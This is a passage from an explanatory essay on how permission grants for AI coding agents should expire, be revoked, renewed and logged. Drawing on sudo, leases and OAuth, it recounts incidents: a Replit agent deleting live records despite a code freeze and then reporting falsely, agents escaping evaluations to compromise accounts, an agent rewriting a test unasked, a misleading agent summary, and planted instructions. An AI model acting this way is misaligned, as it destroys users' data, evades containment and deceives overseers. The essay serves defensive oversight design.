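Inaccurate reports are a further problem for a session grant because, once the prompts have stopped, Ana learns what the agent did mainly from its own summary. At 15:40 that summary is misleading. The team needs the program itself to log every call that ran under the grant. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied cared about being able to work out afterwards what had happened. The researchers recommend that permission systems keep their limits in place when an agent changes its plan, and separate what the agent may do from what the user asked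 for. When the agent rewrote the test, for example, it was allowed to edit the file, but Ana had never asked it to.

### What a prompt could have stopped

Within its scope, a broad session grant has much the same effect as turning prompts off, so incidents that occurred without prompts give some idea of what can go wrong. A prompt can prevent harm only if the call passes through the approval gate, somebody is there to answer, the prompt shows what is dangerous about the call, and the person reads it.

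| Incident | Cause | Damage | Could a prompt have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | an agent with working database credentials and no gate | deleted live records, later restored | probably |
| 80 reports of file damage | the user had switched on automatic approval | lost or damaged files | in some cases |
| 31 reports of file damage | the prompt showed too little | lost or damaged files | only a more informative one |
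| Hugging Face, 2026 | agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation | compromised accounts and access to the company's systems | unlikely |
| OpenAI training run, September 2026 | a gap in the network restrictions | OpenAI halted the run and similar work | unlikely |

The two OpenAI incidents were failures of containment. Digital Trends reports that in the larger one, agents left their evaluation, compromised outside accounts and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Eastern Eye reports that more than 1,000 agents were involved. If each of 1,000 agents made one call a minute that needed approval, and a person took 20 seconds over each, OpenAI would have needed about 333 people answering prompts continuously. In the September incident, the agent got out through a gap the company didn't know it had left open. An approval gate might have flagged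 the call, but only if someone had thought to write a rule for it.

The file-damage reports, from the study of 290 cases in the last section, are closer to the situation of Ana's team. A prompt probably wouldn't have prevented all 80 cases of automatic approval, because people miss a lot even when they are asked. If each of those users had seen one prompt for the damaging call and caught it at the rate of Anthropic's testers (13.6%), they would have prevented about 11 of the 80. At the rate in Yan's experiment (59.6%), they would have prevented about 48. Both estimates are rough and assume the prompt would have shown the danger.

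The Replit incident is the clearest case for a permission prompt. The user had already declared a code freeze, so a request to change the live database would have reached someone who had already decided against changes. No prompt could have prevented the agent's false report afterwards, because the report was an ordinary reply, not a tool call. The freeze was an attempt to withdraw permission mid-session, but the agent's credentials kept working.

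## Whether a grant can be withdrawn in time

Telling an agent to stop, as the Replit user did, doesn't withdraw its permission. To withdraw it, the gate has to refuse the agent's next call, and by then earlier calls may already have done the damage.

Suppose the agent changes the download address in the installation guide at 13:10, and the maintainer notices at 13:15. The session grant for file writes is still in force, and the agent makes four calls a minute, so about 20 calls could have run in between. Some may have started programs that are still running. If the maintainer had been at lunch until 14:00, about 200 calls could have run, unless the grant had ended on its own.

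### Four ways a grant can end

| Ending | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | the approver, who sets a time in advance | the grant ends at that time |
| Use count | the approver, who sets a number in advance | the grant ends after the last use, which may never come |
| End of session | whoever closes the chat or restarts the program | the grant continues, possibly for weeks |
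| Revocation | someone who notices a problem and has the right to withdraw the grant | the grant continues until something else ends it |

Expiry and use counts suit unattended jobs best because they work even if nobody notices a problem, but neither is enough alone. A grant limited only to three uses may still have one left months later, when everyone has forgotten it, while an expiry alone lets the agent make as many calls as it can before the grant runs out.

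The end of a session is harder to predict, and closing the window may not end it. For example, when an editor connects to Codex through its app server, the conversation stays loaded after the editor disconnects until 30 minutes have passed with nobody connected and no activity. If the agent is still working, the conversation stays loaded for longer.

### Sudo's five-minute timer

Time-limited permission is much older than AI agents. Sudo, a program on Linux and similar systems, lets a user run commands with an administrator's privileges. After typing a password, the user can run more commands without retyping it until a time limit expires. The default limit is five minutes according to the manual page *sudoers_timestamp(5)*, but 15 minutes on Debian, a version of Linux, according to Debian's *SUDOERS_TIMESTAMP(5)*.

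By default, sudo keeps a separate record for each terminal, so typing the password in one window doesn't authorise commands in another. The record includes the terminal's session number and the session's start time, where the system provides it, which helps prevent a later login from reusing the record. Where possible, sudo uses a clock that never runs backwards and keeps counting while the computer sleeps. If the clock stopped during sleep, a 30-minute grant could pause when somebody closes a laptop on Friday and resume when they open it on Monday.

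A user can also clear the record early. In *Comparing -k and -K*, Miller (2022), sudo's main developer, explained that `sudo -k` clears the record for the current terminal session and `sudo -K` clears it for all of that user's sessions. An agent program needs both options. Revoking Ana's grant in one chat is enough if she chose the wrong folder, but not if somebody has taken over her account.

Sudo restarts its five-minute timer with every new command (Sudo, 2022), which would be dangerous for an agent. People take breaks, so the timer eventually runs out. An agent making four evenly spaced calls a minute never pauses for more than 15 seconds, so its permission would last as long as the job. Even checking whether the authentication was still valid restarted the timer, until version 1.9.12 added an option to check without extending it. An agent's grant should therefore expire at a fixed time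 after approval, and neither calls nor status checks should change that time.

### Leases and the cost of renewal

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed time limits for a different problem. When several computers keep copies of a file, a change on one can leave the others with an old version. In their design, a server leases the file to a computer for a fixed term. If another computer tries to change the file during that term, the server must get the leaseholder's approval or wait for the lease to end.

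If the leaseholder has crashed or lost its connection, the server doesn't need to reach it, because the lease will end anyway. Similarly, a maintainer who can't reach a helper agent on another machine at least knows when the agent's permission will run out.

A shorter term reduces that wait but requires more renewals. Study notes on *Leases* give ten seconds as an example of an efficient short term. Gray and Cheriton found longer terms considerably more efficient for files that are read often and rarely changed. They describe how the Andrew file system started with an effective term of zero, checking every time, and later switched to an effectively infinite one. For an agent, a zero term is equivalent to confirming every action, and an infinite term to a permanent "always".

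The table below compares the options for an eight-hour job with four calls a minute, or 1,920 calls in total. The last column assumes a person spends 20 seconds on each approval.

| Term | Approvals needed | Most calls under one approval | Time spent approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96 | 20 | 32 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 120 | about 5 minutes |
| 2 hours | 4 | 480 | about 1 minute |
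| 8 hours | 1 | 1,920 | 20 seconds |

Leases assume that the computers' clocks nearly agree and that a faulty computer stops working rather than breaking the rules. An agent that follows a planted instruction might ignore an expiry time, so the gate or the service receiving the call has to enforce it, using a clock the agent can't change.

### How many calls get through

The number of calls that can start under a grant is:

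```
calls = min(U, r × min(T, d))

U = uses allowed
r = calls per minute
T = minutes until expiry
d = minutes until a revocation takes effect
```

With *r* = 4 calls per minute and no use limit, a 30-minute grant allows up to 120 calls. Revoking the grant after 5 minutes cuts the maximum to 20, though commands still running may have further effects.

| Grant | Nobody revokes it | Revoked after 5 minutes |
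|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, 10 uses | 10 | 10 |
| 30 minutes, no use limit | 120 | 20 |
| 8-hour session | 1,920 | 20 |
| 5-minute timer that restarts with each call, in an 8-hour job | 1,920 | 20 |

If somebody is watching closely, an eight-hour grant is no worse than a 30-minute one on this measure, but overnight it allows 16 times as many calls. Expiry can also prevent misuse that would start after the grant ends. If the maintainer's approval at 10:05 had lasted 30 minutes, the agent couldn't have used it to change the download address at 13:10.

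Like the earlier risk estimate, these counts treat a command that deletes 400 files the same as one that corrects a spelling mistake.

### Revoking a grant, step by step

To revoke the file-write grant completely, the maintainer and the agent program have to do six things:

1. Find the grant, including who gave it and what it covers.
2. Remove it everywhere the program has stored it.
3. Cancel calls that have passed the gate but haven't started.
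4. Stop commands that are already running, or decide to let them finish.
5. Withdraw any permission that helper agents received from it.
6. Cancel passwords, keys or tokens that the agent obtained under it.

Finding the grant takes time, so it makes sense to block new calls first. For shell commands in OpenClaw, the safer option in an emergency is to set the machine's security policy to `deny`, which blocks them all. According to OpenClaw, setting the machine's policy to ask every time overrides saved "always" approvals without deleting them. But if nobody can answer, a fallback of `allowlist` may still let the listed commands run.

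A program may also store one approval in several places. The Codex code change *whitelist command prefix integration in core and tui (#7033)* makes Codex add an approved command pattern to the current conversation's memory and to a file for later conversations. Deleting the pattern from the file doesn't remove it from memory, and Simplified Guide warns that running Codex sessions keep the rules they loaded at startup. To withdraw a saved rule immediately, the user has to delete it and close or restart those sessions.

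OpenClaw saves approvals on each machine that runs commands, so the maintainer has to remove an approval from every machine that has it. OpenClaw's local policy command doesn't update the other machines.

The program has to look up the grant again just before running a queued call, because the maintainer may have withdrawn permission while the call was waiting. For example, if a call passes the gate at 13:14 and waits behind a slow one until 13:16, a check only at the gate would miss a withdrawal at 13:15.

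### Commands and helpers that are still running

Removing a grant doesn't normally stop a command that started under it. In Codex, stopping the agent's current turn and stopping its background commands are separate requests. According to a developer's note in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex, interrupting the agent used to stop background commands too, but the developers changed it to leave them running. This lets a programmer interrupt the agent while keeping a test server running, but a maintainer who presses the stop key could wrongly assume that everything has stopped.

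Stopping a command can also do harm. If the agent is halfway through moving a folder, the maintainer may prefer to let it finish and then reverse the move. But if a command is uploading customer data, it needs to be stopped immediately. A revocation screen should therefore list the running commands, with a button to stop each one and another to stop them all. Even the second button may not stop work on another computer. If the agent has started a build on the team's server, somebody has to cancel it there.

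Helpers are easier to stop if they have no independent copies of the permission. The gate can record which grant each helper's permission came from and check that grant before every call. Removing the grant then stops all the helpers that rely on it, including those started by other helpers. If a helper instead holds a credential that a service accepts without checking the original grant, the maintainer has to cancel the credential or wait for it to expire. In that case, the link-checking helper described earlier could keep reading the documentation for up to 20 minutes.

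None of this reverses what the agent has already done:

| Effect | Can the team undo it? |
|---|---|
| An edit to a file already saved in the repository's history | yes, by restoring the old version |
| Tom's notes, overwritten before he saved them to that history | no, unless a backup exists |
| A change pushed to the team's server | partly, since colleagues or a build may have used it |
| An email or chat message that someone has read | no |
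| Data published on the web | no, since removing the page doesn't remove copies |
| A leaked password | no, but the team can replace the password |

If the nightly job has already put the changed download address on the website, the address should be treated as published data. The team can correct the page, but that won't fix the computers of people who have already installed something from the wrong address.

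### Tokens that outlive the grant

To publish Ana's tidy-up, the agent may obtain a token that gives it access to the team's server. Unless the program links the token to the grant, withdrawing the grant leaves the token working.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009, 2013) describes how a program can ask the issuer to cancel a token. The request comes from the program that received the token, so if the agent's program has crashed, the maintainer needs another way to cancel the token, such as the issuer's administration page. The issuer also reports success when it doesn't recognise the token, so a successful response doesn't prove that the program cancelled the right one.

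Many services issue an access token for making calls and a longer-lasting refresh token for obtaining new access tokens. Cancelling only the access token achieves little if the program can immediately get another. RFC 7009 requires issuers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends the same for access tokens.

Cancelling a token can also take effect late. Some services verify the issuer's signature and the token's expiry time without contacting the issuer, so they don't detect the cancellation. If a token lasts 60 minutes and the maintainer cancels it after 5, it may work for another 55, which is enough for 220 calls at the agent's usual rate. The service could check with the issuer before every call, but each call would then take longer and would fail if the issuer were offline. Reusing each result for up to a minute would reduce the number of checks and limit the delay to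 about a minute.

### What current programs document

| Program and approval | Where it is stored | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Lango, session grant | memory | restart, optional expiry, or removal of one grant or a whole session's grants |
| Codex, session approval | not specified | reportedly on restart or with the conversation |
| Codex, saved rule | a file, and the memory of running sessions | someone deletes the rule and restarts those sessions |
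| OpenClaw, "allow always" | a file on each machine that runs commands | someone removes the entry on each machine |
| Mastra, session grant | the session | end of session |

Lango's design is the most complete of these, but grants expire only if a developer turns expiry on. Lango's documentation describes functions that developers can use to remove grants, but the only approval command it lists for the terminal shows the configuration, so an operator may need the developer to build a way to revoke grants. Lango also stores one-time approvals for retries separately from session grants, so a developer should check that removing a grant also prevents a retry in the current turn.

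The information on Codex session approvals comes from a Codex guide on the documentation site Mintlify, not from OpenAI. The guide says both that they reset on restart and that they last only for the current conversation. These two limits could differ if one running copy of Codex handles several conversations. Saved rules survive a restart, because OpenAI designed them to let later runs skip the prompt.

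Mastra documents how to create and list session grants, but not whether they expire or how to remove them. A developer could set the tool's policy to `deny`, but would need to test whether that overrides an existing grant.

GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* argues that approvals should be kept between sessions because repeated prompts add friction without a security benefit once the user has decided to trust a tool. That is reasonable for a text search limited to one repository. It is less convincing for `npm` commands, which the proposal's example file also allows, because what they do can change whenever somebody edits the project's scripts. The example file includes no expiry dates, so a user who stops working on a project would have to remember to remove its approvals.

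### Renewal for jobs that run all night

The usual objection to short grants is that they interrupt long jobs. If the maintainer's approval lasts 30 minutes and the tidy-up takes eight hours, the agent stops after 30 minutes and the team finds a half-moved repository in the morning. Waking the maintainer for 15 renewals isn't practical.

A separate supervisor program can renew the grant instead. Before the job starts, the maintainer approves an overall limit, such as eight hours, 2,000 calls and only the documentation folder. The supervisor then issues 30-minute grants within that limit. Before each renewal, it checks that nobody has pressed stop, that the maintainer's account is still active, that the job is making progress, and that the agent has not tried to access anything outside the folder.

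The agent must not be able to renew its own grant, because a planted instruction that can get it to misuse a grant could also get it to ask for more time. For the same reason, the supervisor should base its decision on the gate's records rather than the agent's description of its work.

These automatic checks won't catch everything a person would; a changed download address in the documentation folder, for example, might pass all of them. But a colleague who notices a problem at midnight can press stop, and even if the agent's machine is unreachable, its current grant ends within 30 minutes.

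Renewal can fail for harmless reasons too, such as a network fault. The job therefore needs places where it can safely stop:

1. The agent divides the work into small units. For the tidy-up, one unit could be moving a folder, updating the links to it, running the tests and saving the result to the repository's history.
2. It starts a unit only if the grant will last long enough to finish it. If a unit takes up to 4 minutes, the agent doesn't start one with 3 minutes left.
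3. The supervisor tries to renew after 20 minutes, which leaves 10 minutes for further attempts.
4. If every attempt fails, the agent finishes the current unit, saves a list of what remains and exits.

When a unit takes longer than expected, the grant may expire partway through. The supervisor, which has its own narrow permission to restore the last saved version, can then undo the unfinished unit. Giving the agent extra time to clean up would be risky if someone had stopped the job because the agent was misbehaving.

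Renewing a grant every 30 minutes works badly when a unit of work can't be both short and reversible. A database migration, for example, may run for two hours and leave the database unusable if it stops partway. It is better to give that one command a longer grant, preferably while somebody is available to watch it. An email to 300 customers is easier to divide. The agent can send it in groups of 20, so stopping after the first group spares the other 280 people.

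### What a log has to record

Revocation depends on somebody noticing the problem, and the agent's own summary may leave it out. For the change at 13:10, a useful log entry would look something like this:

```
time:       13:10:22
call:       file_write, docs/install.md
change:     download address, with old and new text
requester:  Ana, team chat, thread "Tidy-up"
grant:      17, from the maintainer at 10:05
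agent:      tidy-bot, with model version
last read:  contrib/notes.md
result:     succeeded
```

The maintainer can use the grant number to find every other call that ran on the same approval. The last file read is a first clue to where the planted sentence was. The log should also include refused calls, since an agent that has tried five forbidden paths may be about to find one that works. It should also record the time of any revocation, so the team can check whether later calls still got through.

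Current programs record parts of this. OpenClaw uses the same identifier for an approval request and the command that runs after it, so an operator can connect the two. For each saved approval, it keeps the last matching command and when it ran. That helps an operator remove unused approvals, but an operator investigating misuse also needs the earlier matches.

According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, Codex records whether a call was approved and whether the decision came from a user or from the configuration. The details the manual lists for this record don't include which earlier approval the call relied on. Codex sends these records to an outside log only if somebody turns that on. It sends them in batches, so a forced shutdown could lose the last few entries, which might be the ones the team most needs.

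A log is safer stored off the agent's machine, because an agent with enough access could change a log stored there. The log also needs protection, since the full tool-call arguments it records may contain passwords or customer data. The gate can remove known secrets before saving an entry and save a fingerprint of a sensitive file instead of its contents.

A person or a program then has to read the log. If the maintainer checks it once a day, the 13:10 change could go unnoticed for almost 24 hours. An automatic alert sent the first time a grant is used outside `tidy/` could reach the maintainer within a minute, after the agent has made about four more calls.
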